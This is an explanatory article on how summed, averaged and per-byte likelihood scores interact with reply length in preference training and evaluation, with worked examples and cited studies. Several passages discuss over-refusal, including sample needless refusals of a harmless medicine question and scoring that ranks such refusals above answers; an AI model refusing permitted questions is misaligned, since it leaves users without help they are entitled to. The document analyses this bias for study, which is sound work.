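# Do summed, averaged or per-byte likelihoods favour short refusals or verbose hedging?

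## The three scores and the two kinds of reply

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Developers mainly use these probabilities to generate replies, one small unit at a time, but they also use them to score existing replies by how probable they are under the model. These scores help to train chatbots on people's preferences and to mark multiple-choice tests, and automatic graders can use them too. Each unit of a reply has its own probability, so a developer has to combine them by adding their logarithms, averaging the logarithms, or dividing their sum by the length of the text in bytes. This choice can change which of two replies scores higher when one is much longer than the other. Chatbots' replies to awkward requests vary greatly in length, from one-line refusals to long answers full of caveats. A scoring method that systematically favours either kind, regardless of quality,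 will push a model or a test result towards it.

### From token probabilities to a score

Models process and predict text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, splits "don't" into "don" and "'t" (Kiegeland, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2026, *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory*). At each position the model computes a raw number for every token in its vocabulary and converts these into probabilities that sum to one. The textbook chapter *Large Language Models* gives an example with a toy vocabulary of four tokens. After the words "So long and thanks for", raw numbers of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08, and the most likely next token is "all".

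The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. This is the chain rule, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) sets out for sentences. A product of several hundred probabilities is so small that a computer may round it to zero, so programs add the logarithms of the probabilities instead, which gives the logarithm of the product. No probability exceeds 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so a log-probability is never positive. It is zero only where the model gives the next token a probability of 1. A reply that scores −5 is more probable than one that scores −50.

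Let *x* be the prompt and *y* a reply of *n* tokens that takes up *B* bytes. The summed log-likelihood is

$$S(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position *t*. The mean log-likelihood is $S/n$, and the per-byte log-likelihood is $S/B$. Dividing by a measure of length, in either unit, is length normalization. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, describe all three scores. Their sums run over the tokens of the answer alone: the prompt supplies context and contributes no terms of its own.

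This example assumes that a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits the reply "I can't do that." into six tokens. The probabilities are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Token | Probability | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| I | 1/2 | −0.693 |
| can | 1/4 | −1.386 |
| 't | 1/2 | −0.693 |
| do | 1/8 | −2.079 |
| that | 1/2 | −0.693 |
| . | 1/2 | −0.693 |

The probabilities multiply to 1/512 and the logarithms add up to −6.24, which is the summed log-likelihood. Dividing that by the six tokens gives a mean of −1.04. The text has 16 bytes, counting spaces and a plain apostrophe, so the per-byte score is −0.39.

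*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) writes the length-normalized likelihood as the probability of the reply raised to the power 1/*n*, which is the geometric average of its token probabilities. Here that is the sixth root of 1/512, or about 0.35, and its logarithm is the mean score, −1.04. The mean score therefore describes the typical token of a reply, whereas the sum describes the reply as a whole.

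The advantage of bytes is that they do not depend on the tokenizer. A different model might treat "can't" as one token. The reply would then have five tokens, and the mean would have a different divisor even though the text was the same. The byte count would still be 16. Accented letters and Chinese characters take more than one byte each, but two models that score the same text will still divide by the same number.

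So far the example leaves out the end-of-sequence token, which a model produces to end its reply. This token has a probability like any other, and *The Harmonic Structure of Information Contours* (2025) describes it as the probability that the text stops at that point. In Jurafsky and Martin's example of restaurant queries, a sentence that has reached the word "food" ends there with probability 0.68. They explain that without an end symbol, the probabilities of all sentences of each length would sum to one, so there would be a separate distribution for each length instead of a single distribution over all sentences.

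Whether the score includes the end token matters somewhat for refusals. If the sum omits it, the score of "I can't do that." is what Kiegeland and colleagues call a prefix probability, the probability that a reply begins with these words. That probability also covers every longer refusal that opens the same way and goes on to give reasons. Suppose the model stops after the full stop only one time in twenty. Including the end token then lowers the summed score from −6.24 to −9.23 and the mean, now over seven tokens, from −1.04 to −1.32. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) counts the end token as part of the reply, while *InSPO* (2025) treats leaving it out as an option when the two replies being compared break off differently.

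### Where developers have to choose

The choice among the three scores arises in preference training, multiple-choice scoring and, less often, automatic grading. Preference training, which teaches a model to favour some replies over others, usually uses the sum by default. The most common method is direct preference optimization (DPO). Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation of an open-source training tool, describes a standard setting that uses the probability of the whole reply; users have to select the option to divide by the token count. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also describes the undivided version as more common in production, but there are recent exceptions. *Limite 1B* (2026), for example, is the technical report on a language model whose developers trained it with the mean. In multiple-choice scoring, the basic procedure is to pick the answer with the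 highest summed log-likelihood. Biderman and colleagues, whose Language Model Evaluation Harness is a popular program for such tests, also provide a per-byte version called "acc_norm" where it applies. They note that the developers of GPT-3 used sums for some tasks and per-token means for others. Automatic grading of free-form replies mostly avoids the choice, because the usual grader is a judge, a language model that reads the reply and writes a verdict without using the reply's likelihood. One reason for using a judge is that many companies do not release their models' log-probabilities. A grader that does work from likelihoods can use any of the three scores.

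### Preference pairs and the log-ratio

Preference training uses preference pairs, each consisting of two replies to the same prompt, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. The labels usually come from people. *Large Language Models* gives the example of a user who asks how to embezzle money. The chosen reply is a refusal noting that embezzling is a felony, and the rejected reply starts to explain fake expense reports. A pair can also have a good answer as the chosen reply and a needless refusal as the rejected one.

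DPO scores a reply using its log-ratio, which is the reply's log-likelihood under the model being trained minus its log-likelihood under a frozen reference model. If the user supplies no reference model, the software that Hugging Face documents uses the model as it was before DPO training. If training raises the probability of "I can't do that." from 1/512 to 1/128, the log-likelihood rises from −6.24 to −4.85, and the log-ratio is 1.39. If the probability instead falls to 1/2048, the log-ratio is −1.39.

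Unlike a log-likelihood, a log-ratio can be positive. It measures how much more or less probable the reply has become since training began. At the first step the two models are identical, so every reply has a log-ratio of zero, whatever its length. Arguments about length that hold for plain log-likelihoods therefore do not automatically apply to log-ratios. The choice between summing and averaging remains, because the log-ratio is a sum with one term for each token. Standard DPO uses the sum, while *Limite 1B* divides it by the number of tokens, which would turn the 1.39 above into 0.23. Training then pushes the log-ratio of the chosen reply above that of the rejected one.

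### Refusals, hedges and padding

"Short refusals" and "verbose hedging" are loose labels, and they often cause confusion by grouping replies that do different things. Suppose someone asks whether an adult can take ibuprofen and paracetamol together. At least four replies are possible.

| Kind of reply | Sample |
|---|---|
| Short refusal | I can't help with that. |
| Refusal with reasons | I can't advise on combining medicines, because the right dose depends on your health and a mistake could harm you. A pharmacist can tell you. |
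| Hedged answer | Probably yes, for most healthy adults, though it may not suit you if you have kidney trouble. |
| Padded answer | Great question! Many people wonder about painkillers, and it is always good to ask. The answer is yes, you can take them together. So, in short, yes. |

A refusal is a reply that declines to do what the user asked, either in one line or with reasons. Both refusals in the table are probably cases of over-refusal, since the question deserved an answer. The refusal with reasons is easy to mistake for the hedged answer, because both are about health and risk and have similar lengths, but only the hedged answer tells the person what they wanted to know. A reply that opens with "I'm not a doctor, but" and then answers the question is a hedged answer, however reluctant it sounds.

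A hedge is wording that expresses uncertainty or limits a claim. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) takes the idea from linguistics. George Lakoff argued in 1973 that membership in a category is a matter of degree and that hedges make statements fuzzier or less fuzzy. Fraser later stressed that hedges let speakers show how committed they are to a claim. The same paper warns that language models' hedges do not reliably track the models' internal confidence, so it is safer to treat hedging as a property of the text. Researchers often measure it by counting words from a list. The list in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) includes "might", "perhaps", "probably" and "unclear". A count based on that list would include "probably" and "may" in the hedged answer above, but not "this is not medical advice", a disclaimer that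 limits a reply without containing any word of doubt.

Padding is text that lengthens a reply without adding information. The remark about kidney trouble is not padding, since it tells some readers that the answer does not apply to them. "Everyone is different" would be a borderline case, a hedge in form that hardly tells anyone anything. (Programmers also use the word for the meaningless filler tokens that bring the replies in a batch to equal length. Training code masks those out, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* explains, and they have no bearing on the matter.)

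*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) presents a taxonomy of how models refuse in practice. The researchers put 200 harmful prompts to 12 models, four of which they ran both with and without a reasoning mode, giving 3,200 replies. Of the prompts, 132 came from SORRY-Bench, a test set for refusals, and 68 from a collection of real chatbot conversations. Using a codebook and 25 worked examples, GPT-5.5 coded whether each reply delivered what the user had requested, what reason it gave for declining, and which features of wording it contained, such as apologies, offers of other help, and hedges. To check the coding, two of the researchers labelled 100 replies by hand. GPT-5.5's labels matched their final labels for whether the reply delivered the request in 95 of the 100 cases, and for the reason for declining in 72 of the 77 refusals.

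Of the 3,200 results, 2,461 were refusals. Seventy per cent of these appealed to ethics or harm, and 23 per cent gave no reason. Most of the 567 refusals without reasons came from older models, with GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models producing 390 of them. GPT-4o used the stock sentence "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request" for nearly three quarters of its own. None of the 2,461 refusals was coded as hedging.

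In this taxonomy, that zero counts only phrases that soften the refusal itself, such as "I don't think I can do this". GPT-5.5 coded wording only in refusals, and all the prompts were harmful, so the result does not cover caveats in answers or needless refusals of harmless requests. The check on the coding is also weaker here than elsewhere. The hand-labelled refusals contained no hedges, so they could not show whether GPT-5.5 would recognise one, and the codebook's rule was to leave a feature out when in doubt. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.8, did mark one hedge in the hand-labelled set. Still, only a very large undercount would overturn the main point, that these models refuse harmful requests flatly. When their refusals run long, the extra words are mostly reasons, moral criticism and offers of something else.

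Refusals in the "no reason given" category can still be long. In one of the worked examples, a user asks how to end their life, and the reply offers sympathy and a crisis line at some length. Because it never says why it withholds the information, it falls into the same category as GPT-4o's single-sentence reply. Li and colleagues coded what refusals contain but did not report how long they are, so anyone who wants to know whether a score favours short refusals also has to count the tokens.

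## How length changes each score

A longer reply has more terms in its summed log-likelihood. The mean and per-byte scores also divide that sum by a larger number. Adding a sentence to a finished reply, such as a closing caveat, shows the effect most clearly.

### The break-even rule

Suppose the original reply *y* has *n* tokens with an average log-probability of *a*, and the added text *z* has *m* tokens with an average of *b*. The tokens of *y* keep their old log-probabilities, because each depends only on the text before it. The new sum is

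$$S(yz \mid x) = na + mb.$$

Since *b* is negative, adding a sentence lowers the sum, whatever the sentence says. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) point out in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, a study of machine translation, that every further token lowers the sum, because the function that converts a model's raw numbers into probabilities never yields exactly 1.

The new mean is a weighted average of the two old ones:

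$$\frac{na + mb}{n + m} = a + \frac{m}{n+m}(b - a).$$

The mean log-likelihood per token rises exactly when the average for the added tokens, *b*, is greater than the average for the original reply, *a*. Likewise, the per-byte score rises exactly when the addition has a higher log-likelihood per byte than the original reply. As a reply grows, the sum can fall without limit, but the mean stays between *a* and *b*. If a model appends one caveat after another, the mean approaches that of the caveats alone, whether or not they improve the reply.

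The end-of-sequence token complicates the rule for the sum. If the score includes it, each reply's score also depends on how likely the model was to stop where that reply ends. In the earlier example, "I can't do that." scored −9.23 partly because the model stopped after the full stop only one time in twenty. Suppose the model usually goes on with a stock second sentence, whose token log-probabilities add up to −2, and then stops with probability 0.9. The longer refusal scores −8.34, which is higher. An extra sentence can therefore raise the summed score of a complete reply, but only if the model was unlikely to stop earlier.

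### A refusal, an answer and a caveat

In this invented example, a user asks a question that deserves an answer. The refusal is "I can't help with that.", which has 7 tokens and 23 bytes. The direct answer has 40 tokens and 180 bytes. The hedged answer is the direct answer followed by a stock caveat of 60 tokens and 330 bytes. The average log-probability per token is −0.25 for the caveat and −0.80 for the answer, on the assumption that caveats vary less from question to question than answers do.

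| Reply | Tokens | Bytes | Sum | Mean | Per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 7 | 23 | −3.5 | −0.50 | −0.152 |
| Direct answer | 40 | 180 | −32 | −0.80 | −0.178 |
| Answer with stock caveat | 100 | 510 | −47 | −0.47 | −0.092 |
| Answer with unusual caveat | 100 | 510 | −92 | −0.92 | −0.180 |

Among the first three replies, the sum ranks the refusal first and the hedged answer last. The mean and the per-byte score both rank the hedged answer first and the refusal second. No score ranks the direct answer first, though it is arguably the best of the three. Switching from the sum to the mean here would only replace a preference for the refusal with a preference for the hedged answer.

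The caveat helps only because its stock wording is predictable. The last row of the table has a caveat of the same length whose tokens average −1.0, perhaps because it describes a rare drug interaction. The mean falls from −0.80 to −0.92 and the per-byte score falls slightly, so this reply comes last under all three scores. Length normalization therefore favours predictable caveats, although a caveat written for the question is likely to be more useful than boilerplate.

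Under the mean, the hedged answer beats the direct answer whenever the caveat averages more than −0.80 per token, but it beats the refusal only when the caveat averages more than −0.30. For example, a caveat averaging −0.50 would raise the hedged answer's mean to −0.62, but the refusal would still rank first.

### Tokens against bytes

Per-token and per-byte scores will often rank texts the same way, since a typical token has about four bytes. They can disagree when one text has longer tokens than another. In the table, the direct answer has 4.5 bytes per token and the caveats have 5.5. If a caveat averaged −0.90 per token, adding it would lower the per-token score from −0.80 to −0.86 but raise the per-byte score from −0.178 to −0.169.

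The per-token mean and the per-byte score can disagree even when two answers have the same number of bytes. Suppose two hypothetical answers are 60 bytes each, the first with 10 tokens and a sum of −12, the second with 20 tokens and a sum of −16. The second scores higher on the mean (−0.8 against −1.2), but the first scores higher per byte (−0.20 against −0.27). When byte counts are equal, the per-byte score always ranks texts in the same order as the sum. The mean can reverse that order just because the tokenizer split one text into more tokens.

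*Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) reports a case of this in a grammar test that compares a model's probabilities for singular and plural verbs. For some verbs, the singular form took two tokens and the plural form one. After the early stages of training, the two-token form always had the higher mean score, probably because the first half of a split word makes the second half easy to predict. If the halves score −6 and −0.2, their mean is −3.1, which is higher than a one-token verb's score of −5, even though the one-token verb is more probable.

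*LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2026) tries to fix a related problem in classification, where a model chooses from a fixed list of labels. It leaves out tokens that are fully determined by earlier ones and averages over the rest, which may reduce the bias that normalization introduces. Open-ended replies have no fixed list, so no token is fully determined, although many are nearly determined.

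Per-byte scores have a similar weakness. In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained models that predict text one byte at a time. Many bytes had almost no loss, and the large losses clustered near the boundaries of short chunks of text. After "pharmac", for instance, the remaining letters of "pharmacist" should add little loss, yet each one enlarges the divisor. A reply full of long, predictable words will therefore tend to score well per byte.

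Per-byte scores also depend on the script. Meister (2026), in *TokEval*, a set of tools for evaluating tokenizers, notes that a Latin letter takes one byte, a Chinese, Japanese or Korean character three or four, and an emoji four. An emoji may therefore add more to the divisor than a short word with the same log-likelihood.

A per-byte score also depends partly on the tokenizer, which affects the string's probability but not its byte count. Meister cites an experiment by Lesci and colleagues (2025) in which a string was up to 17 times as probable when it had its own token as when it was split into two. A factor of 17 adds 2.8 to the natural log of the probability. That would change the per-byte score of the 23-byte refusal by 0.12, enough to alter its rank, but would change the score of the 510-byte hedged answer by less than 0.006.

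### Empty translations and empty replies

In the invented example, the gap between −3.5 and −32 makes the refusal about two trillion times as probable as that particular answer. Experiments on real models have found an extreme version of this preference for short text when searching for the single most probable output, which is the one with the highest sum.

Translation systems do not normally find the most probable output, because they use beam search, which builds translations from left to right and keeps a fixed number of candidates at each step. Stahlberg and Byrne designed an exact search that uses the fact that a summed log-likelihood cannot rise as a translation gets longer. Once a partial translation scores below the best complete one, the program can discard it and all its continuations. They ran the search on 2,169 English sentences with an English-to-German model. For 51.8 per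 cent of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty.

Beam search with ten candidates never returned an empty translation. It reached 30.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, while exact search reached 2.1. Beam search worked because it failed to find the translations that scored highest under the model. Empty translations also scored highest under three other models, for between 25.8 and 47.7 per cent of sentences. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be more than a quarter of the source's length, the results still clustered at short lengths.

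*Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation* (Murray and Chiang, 2018) traces the problem to the way models generate text token by token. In its example, a sentence about British rowers, stopping at the first step gave the empty translation a score of −10.1, so a real translation could win only if its token scores summed to more than that. The correct translation had fallen below −10.1 by its third step. At −0.80 per token, the average in the invented answer above, 13 tokens would be enough to fall below it. A score of −10.1 is a probability of about 1 in 24,000, so a model that would almost never produce an empty translation when sampling can still score it above every alternative. When Murray and Chiang widened the beam of a Russian–English system from 10 candidates to 1,000, 37.3 per cent of its translations were empty.

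Murray and Chiang regarded this as a fault in the model, which overestimates the probability of stopping. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, argue that a perfect model could behave in the same way. Suppose a fraction *ε* of the training examples are bad outputs, spread evenly over *K* possibilities, and the rest are spread evenly over *N* good ones. Each bad output then has probability *ε/K* and each good one (1 − *ε*)/*N*, so a bad output is the most probable whenever

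$$\varepsilon > \frac{K}{N + K}.$$

With 10 bad outputs and 20 good translations of a short sentence, a third of the data would have to be bad. With the same 10 bad outputs and 2<sup>100</sup> acceptable abstracts for a scientific paper, about 8 in 10<sup>30</sup> would be enough.

Some models refuse in stock wording, as GPT-4o often did, whereas an answer can be worded in many ways. If a model refuses a harmless question once in a hundred times, always in the same words, and otherwise gives one of a million equally likely answers, the refusal has probability 0.01 and each answer about 0.000001. The summed score therefore ranks the refusal far above every answer, although the model answers 99 times out of 100. This ranking is correct for individual strings, but it is biased towards the refusal when someone uses it to judge which reply is better.

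Yoshida and colleagues also ran exact searches on language models with 7 billion parameters, using 1,000 prompts. The most probable output of LLaMA, which had not been trained to follow instructions, was empty for 70.7 per cent of prompts. The figure was 16 per cent for Alpaca and 7.7 per cent for Guanaco, two versions of LLaMA that other developers had trained on instructions with full responses. Most of the prompts that did not give an empty output from LLaMA asked for a fact with a single answer, while Alpaca and Guanaco tended to give empty outputs for open-ended questions. This fits the argument about the number of acceptable replies.

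These models are old, and an empty reply is not a refusal. The drop from 70.7 per cent also suggests that training on full responses removes much of the effect. The experiments are therefore evidence that summed likelihood favours very short strings, but they do not estimate how often a current chatbot's best-scoring reply would be a refusal.

*MAP's not dead yet* includes an example in which the sum and the mean rank a real model's translations differently. The source is a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand. Yoshida and colleagues searched for the most probable translation overall and at each of several lengths. The means below are their sums divided by the token counts, which include the end-of-sequence token.

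| Most probable translation | Tokens | Sum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 1 | −7.91 | −7.91 |
| Four people died | 4 | −9.22 | −2.31 |
| Four people were killed. | 6 | −9.77 | −1.63 |
| In Thailand, four people died. | 8 | −10.37 | −1.30 |
| A bomb blast in Thailand killed four people. | 10 | −10.63 | −1.06 |
| The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people. | 12 | −9.60 | −0.80 |

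The mean rises with each increase in length, so it selects the longest and most informative translation, while the sum selects the empty one. The sum doesn't fall steadily with length, though, since the 12-token translation scores higher than those with 6, 8 and 10 tokens. Sums are only certain to fall with length when each text continues the previous one, and these translations are separate sentences.

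Researchers in machine translation responded by adjusting the score. When Stahlberg and Byrne added plain length normalization to exact search, the translations went from 0.74 to 1.03 times the length of the human ones, on the subset of sentences where they could run it. BLEU rose from 27.2 to 36.4, slightly below the 37.0 of ordinary beam search, and they concluded that normalization does not fix the model itself.

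Murray and Chiang describe two other corrections. A word reward adds a constant *γ* for each output word, so a word raises the score whenever its log-probability is above −*γ*. A formula from Google's translation system divides the sum by ((5 + *n*)/6)<sup>*α*</sup>, which grows more slowly than length when *α* is below 1. With *α* = 0.6, a common setting, the invented refusal scores −2.3, the hedged answer −8.4 and the direct answer −9.6. This partial normalization produces another order, with the refusal back in first place and the direct answer still last.

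### Length bias that survives averaging

Averaging would remove the effect of length if tokens were equally probable on average in short and long texts, but researchers who estimate a model's uncertainty about its output from likelihoods have found that they aren't. An uncertainty score is usually a log-likelihood with its sign reversed, so higher uncertainty means lower likelihood.

In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025), Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues fitted a straight line to rescaled uncertainty as a function of rescaled output length, using 2,000 examples from each of several datasets. The slopes below are for the model Llama 3.1 8B on four translation tasks, a summarization task and a set of school mathematics problems.

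| Task | Summed uncertainty | Per-token uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Translation into English (four languages) | +0.33 to +0.52 | −0.07 to −0.08 |
| Summarization (XSum) | +0.14 | −0.26 |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | +0.42 | −0.11 |

Averaging reversed the sign of the slope in every task. The reversed slope was much shallower than the original in translation but steeper in summarization. A second model, Gemma 2 9B, showed the same pattern in summarization, with a slope of +0.05 for the summed score and −0.30 for the per-token score.

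A score can reasonably change with length if quality does too, so Vashurin and colleagues also measured quality. In translation, quality hardly depended on length. In summarization, it rose slightly with length (a slope of 0.06 for Llama), which could justify only a small part of the trend in the scores. In mathematics, longer solutions were less often correct (a slope of −0.28), yet the mean likelihood favoured them, while the sum happened to favour shorter ones. Subtracting the fitted length trend made the scores better at identifying good translations, which suggests that much of the trend was unrelated to quality.

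Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, also found correlations with length in question answering, positive for some uncertainty scores and negative for others. They showed that such a bias can go unnoticed when the measure of correctness also depends on length. Some automatic measures count overlapping words and favour short answers, and under these measures token count alone performed competitively as an uncertainty score. When a language model judged correctness instead, token count ranked last.

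Averaged likelihoods are still biased by length, partly because difficult tokens tend to come early. In *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection*, Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026) studied a method that picks training examples by their mean log-likelihood. They collected 20 solutions to each of 800 mathematics problems and divided them into steps, roughly one per sentence. The method favoured solutions with long steps. The first token of a step was usually improbable, because it determines where the argument goes next, and it affects the average less when the step is long. In two of their examples, both steps began with "But". The 8-token step averaged −2.15, and its first token, at −6.69, contributed −0.84 to that average. The 67-token step averaged −0.41, and its first token, at −5.48, contributed only −0.08.

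Averaging dilutes an unlikely token less in a one-line refusal than in a longer answer. Suppose that in the invented refusal the opening "I" scores −3.0 and the other six tokens total −0.5. The mean is −0.50, but without the opening it would be −0.08, well above the stock caveat's −0.25. On those numbers the refusal loses to the hedged answer because the opening token, its only uncertain one, has a seventh of the weight in the average. A caveat at the end of an answer has an advantage because most of the answer's uncertain tokens come before it.

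Whole solutions showed a similar pattern in the same study. For each of the four models that wrote them, the mean rose with total length because later tokens were more probable. (The REFA paper, which describes a method of preference training, also reports a rise with length.) Yet the solutions that the method selected were shorter overall, at about 9,800 tokens compared with 15,400 for the rest, because one model wrote long steps and scored far above the others, which outweighed the effect of total length. Pooling replies from several models can therefore reverse the trend seen within each one.

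Padding has a further advantage when it repeats earlier text. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) reports that the tokens of a repeated sentence become more probable almost every time it recurs, and *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) describes the same effect in reasoning models. By the break-even rule, word-for-word repetition should therefore raise a reply's mean score. These experiments concern verbatim repetition, so they don't show how much a paraphrase such as "So, in short, yes" would raise it.

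However, the mean does not always rise with length. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, sampled 8,000 solutions from a small reasoning model and measured how sharply its predictions concentrated on one token. This measure of confidence is related to likelihood but not the same. On GSM8K, average confidence fell as solutions grew longer (rank correlation −0.50). Among correct solutions to harder problems from another set, it barely changed with length (−0.08). Confidence also dropped sharply at words such as "Wait", where the model begins to reconsider, and took about 50 tokens to recover.

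This agrees with the break-even rule, which depends on how predictable the extra text is. Boilerplate would raise the average, but fresh doubts and second attempts can lower it. Whether caveats in chatbot replies raise the average therefore cannot be determined from evidence about mathematics. It requires the log-probabilities of the caveats themselves.

### Log-ratios

DPO uses log-ratios instead of log-likelihoods, which can reverse the effect of a caveat. In the invented example, suppose the earlier figures of −0.80 per token for the answer and −0.25 for the stock caveat come from the reference model, and training raises them to −0.75 and −0.23. The log-ratio is then +0.05 for each of the 40 answer tokens and +0.02 for each of the 60 caveat tokens.

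| Score under the trained model | Direct answer | Answer with stock caveat |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood, summed | −30.0 | −43.8 |
| Log-likelihood, mean | −0.75 | −0.438 |
| Log-ratio, summed | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| Log-ratio, mean | 0.05 | 0.032 |

With raw likelihoods, the caveat lowers the sum and raises the mean, but log-ratios reverse both effects. The reference model also gives the caveat's fluent wording a similarly high likelihood, so the subtraction cancels most of the benefit of fluency. The log-ratio mainly reflects how much training has changed each token's likelihood, and here training has changed the caveat's tokens less than the answer's.

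The break-even rule for the mean still holds, with log-ratios in place of log-probabilities. The rule for the sum changes because terms can now be positive, so added text raises the sum if its own log-ratio is positive and lowers it if negative. If training had made every token less probable by the same amounts, the sum would fall from −2.0 to −3.2 and the mean would rise from −0.05 to −0.032. Small changes of the same sign add up over a long answer, so a seven-token refusal would need an average of +0.46 per token to match the hedged answer's 3.2.

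The log-ratio of a short, probable reply also has little room to rise. A log-likelihood cannot exceed zero, so a reply's log-ratio cannot exceed the negative of its reference log-likelihood. The refusal has a reference log-likelihood of −3.5, so its log-ratio can reach at most 3.5, even if training makes the refusal certain. The direct answer starts at −32, so its log-ratio can reach 32. Both log-ratios can fall without limit.

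## Summing or averaging in preference training

DPO turns the log-ratios of a preference pair into a loss, a number that training tries to reduce. Let $R_w$ be the summed log-ratio of the chosen reply and $R_l$ that of the rejected reply. The loss for the pair is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(R_w - R_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

The function *σ* maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and *β* is a positive constant that the developer sets. At the first step both log-ratios are zero and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls towards zero as the chosen reply's log-ratio rises above the rejected reply's, and grows if the rejected reply's is higher. With a large *β*, a small gap between the log-ratios brings the loss close to zero, so the model tends to stay closer to the reference model than it would with a small *β*.

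### The weight of each token

Training adjusts the model in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, work out this direction for DPO and for an averaged loss. Under the sum, a small rise in the log-probability of any chosen token reduces the loss by *βd* times the size of the rise, and a small fall for any rejected token does the same, where

$$d = \sigma\big(\beta\,(R_l - R_w)\big).$$

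The factor *d* starts at one half, shrinks towards 0 as the model learns to separate the two replies, and approaches 1 if the model ranks them in the wrong order. It is the same for all tokens in a pair, so every token has the weight *βd*, however long its reply is. If the developer divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens *n* in its reply, the weight becomes *βd/n*.

In the following example, one reply has 50 tokens and the other 200. The sum uses *β* = 0.1, the mean uses *β* = 10, and *d* = 0.5.

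| | Weight per token, 50-token reply | Weight per token, 200-token reply | Total, 50-token reply | Total, 200-token reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.05 | 0.05 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Mean | 0.10 | 0.025 | 5 | 5 |

Summing weights every token equally, so a reply four times as long has four times the influence, while averaging weights every reply equally, so each token of the shorter reply counts four times as much. In a seven-token refusal, each token would have a weight of 0.71 under the mean.

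### Why *β* has to change

The table uses a *β* a hundred times larger for the mean than for the sum. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (September 2026) gives the rule behind this, which is to multiply the sum's *β* by a typical reply length.

Suppose both replies have 200 tokens, and training has raised the log-probability of each chosen token by 0.05 and lowered that of each rejected token by 0.05. The summed log-ratios are 10 and −10, so the gap is 20. With *β* = 0.1, the loss is 0.13 and *d* is 0.12, so training on this pair is nearly complete. The gap between the means is only 0.1. If *β* stays at 0.1, the loss is 0.69 and *d* is 0.50, which are close to their values before training. With *β* = 20, the loss and *d* return to 0.13 and 0.12. When all replies have the same length, averaging gives exactly the same loss as summing if *β* is multiplied by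 that length.

A developer who switches to the mean and keeps the old *β* is therefore making two changes. Common optimizers such as Adam adjust for the overall size of the gradient, so the smaller weights do not simply slow training down. Training keeps pushing on all the pairs about equally hard, including those the model already ranks correctly, and little keeps the model close to the reference model. If the model then performs worse, the cause may be *β* rather than averaging.

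The rule is exact only for replies of the typical length. The same paper warns that rescaling *β* this way does not guarantee that the model's drift from the reference model is limited equally. A fair comparison would try several values of *β* around the rescaled one.

### How the sum can reward length

*SteadyThought* (2026), a paper on preference training for reasoning models, repeats the common criticism that DPO's training signal depends on the length of the replies, because each token adds to the log-ratio. This dependence takes two forms.

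The first effect appears even when the two replies in a pair are equally long. If each token contributes the same amount to the gap, a pair of 400-token replies has four times the summed gap of a pair of 100-token replies, so *d* shrinks sooner and the model stops learning from the long pair earlier. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins* uses a similar construction to show that summing can make two types of prompt look different only because reply lengths vary more for one of them. Averaging removes the difference. The effect changes how much the model learns from long pairs, but does not by itself favour long replies.

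The second form can favour them. Suppose training raises the log-probability of every token in both replies by the same small amount *ε*. The model has learned nothing about which reply is better, yet the summed gap changes by

$$\varepsilon\,(n_w - n_l),$$

where $n_w$ and $n_l$ are the lengths of the chosen and rejected replies. If the chosen reply is longer, the loss falls. Under the mean, the two changes cancel. In UltraFeedback, a popular collection of preference pairs, chosen replies average 269 tokens and rejected replies 235, according to Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*. A uniform rise of 0.05 per token would widen the summed gap of an average pair by 1.7.

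If the chosen replies are shorter, the effect is reversed, so a uniform rise increases the loss and a uniform fall reduces it. The summed log-ratio therefore tends to exaggerate whichever length the labels favour, rather than always favouring long or short replies. Labels that favour thorough, heavily qualified answers would push the model towards longer replies, while labels that favour brief refusals could push it towards shorter ones.

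### SimPO

SimPO drops the reference model and scores each reply by its mean log-likelihood. Its loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{n_w}\log p(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{n_l}\log p(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right),$$

where $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the chosen and rejected replies. The constant *γ* is a margin by which the chosen reply should win. With *β* = 2 and *γ* = 1, the loss stays above 0.69 until the chosen reply's mean is at least 0.5 higher, which makes its typical token about 1.65 times as probable as the rejected reply's. Meng and colleagues tried values of *β* between 2.0 and 2.5 for SimPO and between 0.01 and 0.1 for DPO. With replies of about 250 tokens, the rescaling rule turns 0.01 into 2.5, so the two ranges meet at the lower end of DPO's, although the match is loose because SimPO has no reference model.

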